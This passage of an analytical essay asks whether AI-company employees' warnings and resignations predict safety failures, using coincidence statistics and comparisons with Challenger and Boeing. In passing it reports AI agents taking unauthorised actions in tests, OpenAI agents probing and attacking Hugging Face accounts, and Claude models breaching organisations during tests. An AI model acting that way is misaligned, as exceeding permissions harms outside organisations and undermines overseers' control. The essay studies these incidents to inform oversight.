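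OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. They include access to source code, training data and unreleased models, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI is also reasonably concerned about confidentiality, since an evaluator with an employee's access could carry secrets to a competitor.

Staff protest may not have produced even this limited version. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. The three dismissed researchers had asked the company to keep Altman's promise, and they all regard the November terms as a retreat from it.

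### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release because the model sometimes took unauthorised actions in internal tests.

If one of the testers had warned managers that month that GPT-6.1 would exceed its permissions and damage a customer's systems, a count of public failures would record the warning as a false alarm, because no customer received the model and the damage could not occur.

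Counting a warning as a false alarm when managers prevented the failure makes employees look less accurate if their managers listen. Suppose employees correctly identify ten dangerous releases. If managers ignore every warning, the employees score ten hits. If managers cancel eight of the releases, the same employees score two hits and eight false alarms, and appear to be right only 20% of the time.

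A company may cancel a harmless product, or drop a dangerous one for commercial reasons, so not every cancelled release should count as a prevented failure. There is a stronger case than most for counting GPT-6.1, because testers had observed the fault and OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release for that reason. How much harm the model would have done is unknown. The decision also came only days after OpenAI's second training pause, when its managers had unusually strong reasons to be cautious, so the same test results might not have stopped a release in the spring.

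The restraint was fairly brief, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to thezvi. If that model exceeds its permissions and damages a customer's systems, the hypothetical tester's warning should count as a correct prediction after all, because both the weakness and the harm would match the warning, even though it concerned a different version.

### Does pressure from staff work?

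Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wants more employees to object loudly and sometimes resign in public. He thinks such pressure has often worked because many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing and the companies worry about recruiting and keeping talent.

Amodei says he has seen competition for recruits change how companies behave. He asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi suspects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that some recruits mention whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei also has a stake in this account, since it supports his argument that building frontier AI lets Anthropic improve its competitors' behaviour.

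A dispute over legislation gives Wiblin some support. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary, acting through one federal court, could stop a company from training a dangerous model. It would also have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, though Wiblin objected that states would still be unable to halt training. In his 30 November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules that states could make stricter. However, much of the pressure came from outside the company, and the bill was only a draft.

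OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements in May 2024 is a stronger example, because it took about a week and the company released former staff from the terms they had objected to. Google's response to the Project Maven protests is another, although in 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

Other objections changed little. Daniel Kokotajlo says he suggested to Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that he recalls Altman claiming to agree, but very little changing. Leike's public protest did not save his team or secure its computing power, and the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring say no further protections followed. The Nimbus protesters lost their jobs, and the three researchers OpenAI fired in October had not been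 rehired by early December.

Companies agreed most readily to demands that required little of them and looked bad to refuse, as with the exit agreements. They resisted when agreeing would have meant giving up computing power, a large contract or a launch date. Anthropic's six-week delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 were substantial concessions, but both followed a summer of break-ins that had already alarmed the people in charge. Staff may have more influence after an incident than before it, which would limit how many failures they can prevent by raising concerns.

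Nobody knows how often departures and protests lead to policy changes. A protest that forces a public reversal is easy to remember, while a manager who ignores a memo seldom tells anyone. Some successes are also hidden, because a manager who quietly fixes a problem may never mention who pointed it out.

Fear of losing staff doesn't always make companies more cautious. In November 2023, OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return and defeated the board that had dismissed him. Their protest was probably the most successful by staff in the industry's history, and it showed future directors how hard it would be to overrule a popular chief executive, whether for safety or other reasons.

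## Testing the link against chance and other causes

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, some warnings came true, some didn't, and some failures had no known warning. Listing these cases can't show whether warnings and failures are connected, because some warnings would be followed by failures by chance. If that happens more often than chance would produce, employees' foresight is only one possible reason.

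### How often a failure follows by luck

If failures at a company happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). This follows from dividing each year into *n* short slices, each with a chance of about *r*/*n* of containing a failure. The chance that none of the *nt* slices contains a failure is about (1 − *r*/*n*)^(*nt*), which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the slices get shorter.

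If a company averages two failures a year, the chance of at least one failure after any given date is 86% within twelve months and 39% within three. If it averages one failure every two years, the chances are 39% and 12%. Failures would follow resignations this often even if the two were unrelated. Saying that an incident "followed" a resignation therefore means little unless we know how common such incidents are and how long a gap the speaker would have counted.

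If an employee has perfect foresight, all her warnings come true by their deadline, but a colleague who guesses will sometimes be right by chance. At a company that averages two failures a year, a failure would follow 86% of his guesses within twelve months. A failure within a year of a warning is therefore only about 1.16 times as likely if the warning came from foresight as if it was a guess. At a company that averages one failure every two years, a failure within three months of a warning is about 8.5 times as likely with foresight as with guessing.

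Coincidences also become more likely as more people leave. If ten people resign at well-spaced times from the company that fails once every two years, there is a 71% chance that at least one resignation will be followed by a failure within three months. A critic who mentions only that resignation leaves out the other nine, which show that such a coincidence was likely.

Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, developed a method for testing whether one kind of event tends to precede another. They compared the dates of floods and epidemics within each country, then combined the results across countries, and found evidence that floods had triggered epidemics since the 1950s. Applied to AI companies, their method would separate the share of failures that had a warning beforehand from the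 share of warnings that a failure followed. The first share can mislead on its own, because a company where somebody objects every week will have a warning before every failure, even if the objections have no predictive value.

If *N* warnings fall at random in a period of *T* days, the chance that a given failure has at least one warning in the *w* days before it is 1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*N*. Infobae counted 14 senior departures at OpenAI in roughly the first 250 days of 2026. If each counts as a warning, about 83% of incidents would come within 30 days after a departure by chance.

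A severe failure months after a warning can be stronger evidence of a link than a minor incident days after it, because severe failures are rarer. *A Coincidence Null Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (2020) makes a similar point about noisy signals, where a rare, strong event can be a more significant coincidence than a weak one that came closer in time. If minor incidents happen once a month on average, there is a 21% chance of at least one in the week after any warning. If severe failures happen once every five years on average, the chance of one in the three months after a warning is 5%.

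### Why the rate is hard to know

All these figures are based on a steady rate of incidents, but known AI incidents have become much more common. AI News reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Warnings from AI company staff have also become more common, so warnings and incidents will occur close together more often in later years, even if neither affects the other.

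Researchers also can't simply take a company's failure rate from a public database. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while 27 concern scams and impersonation. Atherton cautions that clusters in the list partly reflect what he chose to research. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

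Failures may also cluster, so that one makes another more likely soon afterwards. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) shows how clustering can mislead a statistical test. The paper uses a simple rule that predicts, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The rule made 85 correct predictions for the world's earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, but never more than 48 when the earthquakes' dates were shuffled 1,000 times. It appears to beat chance easily only because earthquakes cluster.

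Luen and Stark recommend comparing predictions with a simple rule instead. For AI companies, the rule could be "if a company had a failure this quarter, expect another next quarter". After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, that rule would have predicted another failure at xAI between October and December, and the surge of sexualised images began in late December. Employees' warnings are useful to a regulator only if they predict failures better than a simple rule based on public news.

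### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher follows five companies for three years, which gives 60 company-quarters. For each one, she records whether any employee gave a safety warning and whether a safety failure began in the following three months.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| No warning | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

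Failures followed a fifth of all quarters, so by chance alone we would expect failures after 3 of the 15 quarters with warnings, but there were 6. The failure rate was 40% after quarters with a warning and 13% after quarters without one. Warnings occurred in 50% of the quarters that were followed by a failure and 19% of those that were not, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.7.

If the 12 quarters with failures were chosen at random from the 60, the chance that exactly *k* of them would be among the 15 quarters with warnings is C(12, *k*) × C(48, 15 − *k*) / C(60, 15), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding up the chances for 6 or more gives about a 3.5% probability that luck alone would produce an overlap at least this large, which is below the 5% threshold many researchers use for "statistical significance".

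The 3.5% is how often an overlap this large would appear if there were no link, not the chance that the link is a coincidence. If only one in ten suspected links of this kind were real, and studies of this size detected about half of the real ones, more than a third of results this strong would be flukes.

The result is also sensitive to how a single case is classified. If one of the six failures that followed a warning turns out to belong to a quarter without a warning, the overlap falls to 5, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability of doing as well by chance rises to about 13%. Real cases could easily be reclassified this way. The two emails about monitoring at OpenAI count as a hit only provisionally, and Shane Jones's warning about DALL-E 3 is unresolved.

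Incidents shared between companies further weaken the evidence for a link. Suppose that three of the six overlaps came from a single mistake by a contractor that tested models for three companies. If we count that mistake once, 58 company-quarters remain, with 13 warnings, 10 failures and 4 overlaps. Chance alone would produce four or more overlaps about 15% of the time. Real data could have this problem, because the break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved the same contractor.

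Observing the same company repeatedly can create a false link between warnings and failures. Suppose one of the five companies had warnings in 9 of its 12 quarters and failures after 8 of the 12, while the other four together had 6 quarters with warnings and 4 followed by failures, out of 48. By chance alone, we would expect 6 quarters at the troubled company to have a warning and be followed by a failure (9 × 8 / 12), and 0.5 at the others, for a total of 6.5. If the researcher found 6, the table would show that one company has many warnings and many failures, but a new warning there would not help us guess which quarter comes before the next failure.

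Knowing that a company with many complaints also has many failures could still be useful, but it is evidence from only one company, and its 12 quarters are not 12 independent cases. A table of real data would look much like this one, because OpenAI accounts for so many of the known warnings and incidents.

### Haste and other common causes

If a real link survives these checks, an obvious explanation is that rushed schedules lead to both objections and failures. Suppose a company launches 60 products and rushes 20 of them. Half of the rushed launches and a tenth of the others lead to a failure, whether or not anyone objects. Staff object to 16 of the rushed launches and 10 of the others. Failures follow 35% of the launches that drew objections and only 15% of the rest, but the difference disappears if we compare rushed launches only with other rushed launches.

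If rushed schedules cause both the objections and the failures, both should cluster around launch dates. The objections should be mainly about lack of time, and the later failures need not resemble anything employees described. Researchers could use release calendars to see when managers moved a launch forward, and compare test plans with the tests staff completed. If objections still strongly predicted failures among launches with equally tight schedules, that would count against this explanation.

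Haste is consistent with both the objections to GPT-4o's short safety tests and the reply that executives reportedly gave to the emails about monitoring. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a research lab that had grown at "a blistering pace" and concentrated on beating competitors. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a launch deadline can explain the attack only if deadlines for other models took staff or attention away from the prototype.

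Management can cause both safety disagreements and later failures, even without a deadline. Elon Musk reportedly complained at an xAI meeting about limits on Grok's image generator. Minutes of that meeting would help show whether his wishes contributed to both the departures and the harmful images.

### Lost expertise

A departure may also cause a failure because nobody takes over the work. If so, the failure should come after the person leaves, in the area they looked after, and probably with some delay while old safeguards wear out. What they said when they left shouldn't matter. Failures should follow quiet exits from safety posts as often as exits in protest, because someone who leaves because of illness or a better offer takes just as much knowledge with them.

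Such exits are common enough to study. In summer 2026 Weng, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, left the company, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI. Both reasons may be genuine, but a researcher who used only her first statement would have missed the second reason.

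Handover notes and test logs are the best evidence of whether a departure caused a failure, because they can show that a particular check stopped after a particular person left. If the check continued, or the fault began while the person was still there, the departure does not explain the failure. Departures explain the known cases poorly. Users were asking Grok to undress people months before the three xAI departures, and OpenAI's agents had misbehaved since the spring, before Johannes Heidecke announced he was leaving as head of safety systems.

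### Foresight

If employees can foresee failures, later failures should resemble what they described, and people who work with a system should be right more often than colleagues who don't. The warning should also predate the company's first recorded sign of the failure. A dated memo and records of what its writer had seen by then can establish this. Investigators also need the same person's other warnings, since someone who objects to everything will eventually be right by chance.

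One way to test for foresight is to pair each warning with failures at other companies and apply the same matching rules. If the warnings match those failures as well as they match failures at their own companies, their content is not evidence of foresight. The complaint that OpenAI monitored its tests poorly would also match the failure at Anthropic, where nobody noticed the break-ins for about three months. A warning that Grok's image tool could spread illegal images would match very few failures at other companies.

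The warnings from testers who felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off, and from X employees who worried about Grok's images, pass most of these tests, although both groups were partly describing faults they could already see. New evidence complicates the timing of the OpenAI emails. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents took over the accounts of two Hugging Face users and used them to send odd files to the site's servers as early as 13 May, two months before the main attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered this months later. He and others who reviewed the evidence said it looked like probing for a way in, though they found no sign that the agents got in then. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

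An email sent in June could therefore have come after the first known action against Hugging Face. The May probing may have been an early stage of the July attack, so it also shouldn't count as a separate failure that the email predicted.

### Publicity

A public accusation can lead reporters, regulators and the company itself to search old records. More failures then become public after the warning, even though no more are happening. In that case, the publication dates will cluster after the warning but the event dates won't. Public warnings should also appear to predict failures better than private ones do, because a private email doesn't prompt journalists to search. Internal records of who ordered a search, and why, would show in most cases whether the accusation prompted it.

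A close search can produce a cluster of recorded incidents even without a scandal. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, looked closely at the local press and worked backwards, adding a group of incidents from one small country to the database.

Similarly, Anthropic began its own review only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It then urged other AI laboratories to conduct similar reviews, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). Anyone who had criticised Anthropic that June would have seemed to be proved right in July, although the break-ins dated back to April. OpenAI's employees told The New York Times that their company would probably disclose more too, because it was still reviewing what its models had done during tests.

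### Failures that make people leave

People also leave because something has gone wrong. If this is common, departures should be more frequent in the months after a failure than in the months before, and the people who leave should mention the failure. David Robinson's essay about OpenAI's safety culture fits this pattern. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic does too, because the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision.

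If a company keeps a failure quiet, someone who resigns over it may later seem to have predicted it. Incident reports and lists of who received them would show what that person knew. A resignation letter written before the failure would rule out this explanation.

The order of events doesn't prove a connection either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers about eleven weeks after the attack, and two of them had worked on the investigation. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to the incident. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which gives The Wall Street Journal's account, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The three deny mishandling sensitive information and say they had objected internally to new designs that could make models more capable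 but harder to understand or control. If so, the dispute was partly about a failure that hasn't happened, and their objections can still be tested as warnings.

Some evidence in such cases may no longer exist. When OpenAI's security officers examined the researchers' phones, they found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with the outside researcher to disappear.

### Warnings that managers act on

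When managers act on a warning, they may prevent the failure and so hide the link between disagreements and failures. Warnings would then come before cancelled launches, new safeguards and near misses. Failures would tend to come from weaknesses nobody had pointed out, because staff had fixed the others.

In the worked example, 9 of the 15 quarters with warnings passed without a failure. Suppose that managers prevented a failure in three of those nine. Counting those three as failures raises the likelihood ratio from 2.7 to 4.5. The link can therefore look weak, or even absent, when staff judged the risks well and managers responded well.

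This explanation is easy to abuse, because anyone can say that a prediction failed only because people acted on it. A change log or decision memo should show that managers changed something the warning had named, and record their reasons. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra meets much of this standard, because OpenAI cited its own researchers' security concerns as the reason. ChatGPT's adult mode is a less clear case, because OpenAI also gave commercial reasons.

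Comparing warnings that managers acted on with those they ignored can understate how well staff predict failures, because managers choose which warnings to ignore. If managers are good at spotting baseless complaints, few failures will follow the warnings they ignore.

### A study that could settle more

A better study would include every company that trains frontier models, even those with no public disputes, to show how often failures occur without them. The researchers would publish their list of companies, definitions, main time window and rules for matching warnings with failures before starting. One group would then date and classify warnings without seeing the failures, and another would do the same for failures without seeing the warnings. The fairest test would use warnings from 2027 onwards, since much of the history up to 2026 is well known.

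The study would also need to control for ordinary turnover. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, found that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. If safety staff at OpenAI left at that pace, a team of 100 would lose about 18 people a year even if no one disagreed about safety. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or out of date, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company.

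Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at 10 companies, may have better data. In its 2025 figures, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, OpenAI hired 5.7 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left, Anthropic 22 and Meta 3. These ratios can't serve as the control on their own, because a company that doubles its hiring doubles its ratio even if people leave as often as before. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, whose departures attract most of the attention.

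Researchers should compare the share of safety staff who leave each quarter with the share of other technical staff who leave. If both are 5%, safety staff are not leaving unusually fast. If 15% of safety staff leave and 5% of the others do, something about the safety work may be driving them out. But this comparison could hide a real problem, because bad management can drive both groups away. DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving for rivals' pay and shares, but also because of low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Researchers should therefore report results with and without adjusting for departures among other technical staff.

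Researchers would also record each company's headcount, releases and recent failures, then check whether warnings still improve the predictions once these are included. Shuffling the data can help rule out luck. Moving each company's warnings at random among its own quarters accounts for differences between companies, but not for an industry-wide rise in warnings and failures. Exchanging warnings between companies within the same quarter accounts for the industry-wide rise but not for the differences between companies, so the study needs both tests. Warnings that bunch together need extra care. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020), which also uses the flood researchers' method, explains that the usual formula requires the gaps between events to be longer than the time window.

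Three comparisons would help separate the six explanations. Researchers could compare protest resignations with quiet exits from similar posts to look for the effect of lost expertise, and public warnings with private ones to measure the effect of publicity. They could also compare failures before and after each departure to see which usually comes first, the failures or the departure. These tests need internal records, including emails from quarters when nothing went wrong. Companies have a legal reason not to compile such records because, according to the AI Incident Database, documenting a harm can help someone sue over it. Companies might agree to take part if an independent body sealed dated copies of staff warnings until the study ended, and if the law kept lawyers from using them in court.

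Even so, an answer would take years. If the true failure rates were those in the worked example, slightly more than half of studies with 60 company-quarters would get a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. With 120 company-quarters, about 85% would. Five companies produce 20 company-quarters a year, so reaching 120 would take six years, plus at least one more for late disclosures. Using months instead of quarters would add rows to the table but no failures. Including more companies would save time only if they had enough failures to count and disclosed them.

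## What other industries show about staff dissent and later failure

Collecting enough failures for a proper study of AI companies would take years. Researchers in other fields have already used records from thousands of companies to compare what employees report, write and believe with later lawsuits, penalties and injuries.

### Fraud, complaints and staff reviews

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees were the first to expose 17% of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The researchers took their cases from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed the fraud first. At Enron, they credited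 the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the company's whistleblower.

Money had a large effect on who spoke up. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where such fraud is more likely, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protections in a 2002 law had any effect. The number of warnings in an industry may therefore depend heavily on the rewards for giving them as well as on how much is going wrong.

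The sample leaves out accusations that came to nothing, so it can't show how reliable employees are. The employees were also exposing frauds that had already begun, which is easier than predicting future ones.

Companies with more internal complaints do not necessarily have more trouble later. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that used their reporting systems more faced fewer lawsuits. Their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that an increase in use of one standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a company from the average) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 6.9% fewer over three years. Settlements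 over the three years were 20.4% lower. These companies also had fewer government fines, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019).

Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems early. But well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the companies that used the reporting systems most were more profitable. The reports covered harassment, theft and other matters that have little to do with AI safety. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems and has an interest in the result.

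Employees can also reveal trouble without meaning to object. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used anonymous reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They identified words that appeared more often before a company broke the law, combined them into an index, and tested it on separate data. According to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the reviews covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016.

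The reviews improved the predictions only slightly. Campbell and Shang's online appendices report that, given a repeat offender and another company, their model would pick the repeat offender 81.7% of the time with the reviews and 80.0% without them. For criminal violations, the improvement was small enough to be chance. In year-by-year predictions, a company's past violations were the best predictor. The reviews were most useful for longer-term predictions about companies with little history of misconduct.

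Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened about two million fake accounts. In 2012, a year before the Los Angeles Times exposed the bank's sales practices, one employee wrote in a Glassdoor review that everyone lied about their numbers. Others mentioned high sales targets. But all the reviewers that Campbell and Shang quote gave the bank four or five stars out of five, so a count of low ratings would have missed them.

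Average employee ratings fall by 0.20 standard deviations while misconduct is going on, according to Makridis and Zhou's *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*. The fall was concentrated among older employees, people working in the same state as the headquarters, and those more likely to be managers, who probably knew more. This supports giving extra weight to warnings from people with good access to information. Second-hand warnings can still be useful, though. National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers “reflects a positive feedback culture”* describes research in which second-hand reports tended to uncover major company-wide problems, while first-hand ones were usually about minor personal matters.

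### Injuries and what staff think of safety

Psychologists use the term "safety climate" for employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. If employees can sense danger, a poor climate should come before injuries. But injuries may also lead employees to think their workplace is unsafe.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined the results of earlier studies to compare how well injuries and safety climate predict each other. For groups of workers, past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Both are negative here because groups with a better climate had fewer injuries. A correlation of −0.24 means that differences in climate account for only about 6% of the variation in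 later injuries (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

Past injuries predicted opinion slightly better than opinion predicted future injuries. The difference is too small to rely on, since each figure combines only 10 or 11 results and the margins of error overlap heavily. An earlier analysis by Clarke (2006) found the opposite, with −0.33 for opinion predicting later injuries and −0.22 for past injuries predicting opinion. However, it did not separate individuals' opinions from those of groups, whereas Beus and colleagues did.

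The results for particular opinions are more helpful. Employees' belief that managers were committed to safety correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with past ones (−0.22). Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put products first was about this kind of commitment. It was too vague to score as a prediction, but the same complaint from many of his colleagues in a survey would have been some evidence of later safety problems. A survey also includes satisfied employees, whose views are missing from a resignation letter.

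In the injury studies, safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, whereas in the Glassdoor study, reviews were most useful for longer-term predictions. One reason may be that injuries can be dated to when they happened, while regulators often penalise misconduct years afterwards. Regulators fined Wells Fargo, for example, four years after the 2012 reviews.

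Chemical plants may be a closer comparison with AI companies, because one fire or toxic release can harm many people who don't work there. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one company and compared their answers with incidents in the year before and the year after. Sites where employees thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer environmental releases in both years. The strongest correlation, −0.42, was between housekeeping ratings and the more serious releases in the year after the survey.

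Most other answers showed little connection with incidents. Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for environmental incidents, and seven were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. About five would be expected to reach that level by chance even if the answers had no connection with incidents. They had to leave out the most severe accidents, which a regulator would most like to predict, because these were too rare.

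### Exit and voice

So frequent complaints can accompany fewer lawsuits, while people tend to treat a public resignation as a sign of trouble. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a way to reconcile the two. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"), and loyalty makes them more willing to do the latter.

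Nigeria's railways remained poor despite competition from lorries. Hirschman concluded that the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to press for improvements, had switched to lorries. The railway could survive without their business because the state supported it. If a company's most worried employees all leave, internal disagreement may similarly decline without the company becoming safer.

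Suppose two factories each have 100 hazards. Workers at the first trust their managers and report 80 hazards, and the managers fix 70. Workers at the second report only 20, and the managers fix 10. The first factory has four times as many reports but only 30 remaining hazards, compared with 90 at the second. A frustrated worker is also more likely to resign and call a newspaper at the second factory. But a third factory might have 240 reports because it has 300 hazards, so an outsider needs to know what managers did about the reports as well as how many there were.

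Some evidence suggests that employees take concerns outside their company when raising them internally fails. StoneTurn's *COVID 19 Pressure Tests Whistleblower Hotlines Worldwide* (2020) cites an SEC enforcement official as saying that most people who bring tips to the agency do so only after their company refuses to act. According to Audit Analytics, two employees of the medical company MiMedx reported improper accounting to company officials in 2016. The company denied the allegations and sued them, and they countersued. An internal investigation later found misconduct and concluded that the company had to correct its accounts.

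Stubben and Welch's data fit Hirschman's account less well. If working internal channels replaced external complaints, companies with heavily used internal channels should have had fewer reports to regulators, but the researchers found no link between the two. They also didn't measure resignations in protest, so their study doesn't show whether public resignations predict failure.

Hirschman's account also suggests considering what people give up when they leave. An AI researcher with three job offers may resign over a small disagreement, while someone who gives up a fortune probably feels strongly. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

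People who stay can lose influence too. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government. Their colleagues accepted them as the official doubters, then discounted their objections as predictable. The same could easily happen to safety researchers whose job is to raise concerns.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger seals

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The boosters came in sections, and each joint was sealed against hot gas by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. In *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (31 July 1985), he told the company's vice-president of engineering that the first ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed and the second had eroded. If the same thing happened in a field joint, between the booster's main sections, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball"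 whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The memo's text is in Boisjoly's own account, the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*.

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a field joint. Boisjoly had named the system, the weakness and the harm in a memo almost six months earlier. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published the memo. No known warning at an AI company is both as well documented and as closely matched to a later failure.

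Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and few people saw it, but Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that it led Thiokol to set up an official team on the seals, which first met on 15 August. In the memo, Boisjoly didn't mention cold weather, which turned out to be critical, or ask NASA to stop flying. The shuttle flew safely five more times before the disaster, so the danger could have seemed less urgent by January than it had in July.

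On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone that the cold would make the rings too slow to seal. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Much of the discussion compared only flights on which the rings had been damaged, including one on a warm day. The commission later added the flights without damage, which made the link with cold much easier to see. Rings had been damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every colder launch.

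The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the warnings look much clearer now than they did at the time. Flights with damaged seals were followed by flights with undamaged ones. The engineers suspected that cold mattered but couldn't prove it. Damage also became so familiar that engineers and managers approved it through the normal review process, accepting slightly more each time. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". On her account, people mostly followed rules that had gradually come to allow something dangerous. Boisjoly's memo fits this description, since it called flying without fear of failure "the mistakenly accepted position".

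Psychologists have found the same distortion, called hindsight bias, in experiments. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome happened rated it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. A reader who knows about the explosion can't easily judge how alarming the memo was in July 1985, when the O-rings were one of hundreds of shuttle components whose failure could have been fatal.

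Vaughan's argument explains the earlier flights better than it excuses the Challenger launch. By the night before the launch, the engineers who knew the seals best openly opposed it, and the forecast was colder than at any previous shuttle launch. Their evidence was incomplete, but their managers were asking them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when engineers normally had to show that it was safe.

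### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737. On 9 June 2018, as Boeing was increasing production, he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that workers were exhausted, parts were arriving late and people were doing jobs out of order. He recommended pausing the production line, and wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that August.

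Two new 737 Max planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had left the Renton factory within about five months of his email. Someone checking whether staff warnings came true might easily count the email as a correct prediction if they recorded the system as "the 737" and the harm as "a crash".

The main cause was a flaw in the design, which would have been there however well the factory was run. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor per flight, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

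Pierson argues that production defects may explain why the sensors failed, but the evidence is mixed. On the Indonesian plane, the faulty sensor was a replacement that an outside repair shop had miscalibrated, though mechanics had installed it because of problems with the original. Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the plane's production, but American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Boeing called the suggested link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes completely unfounded.

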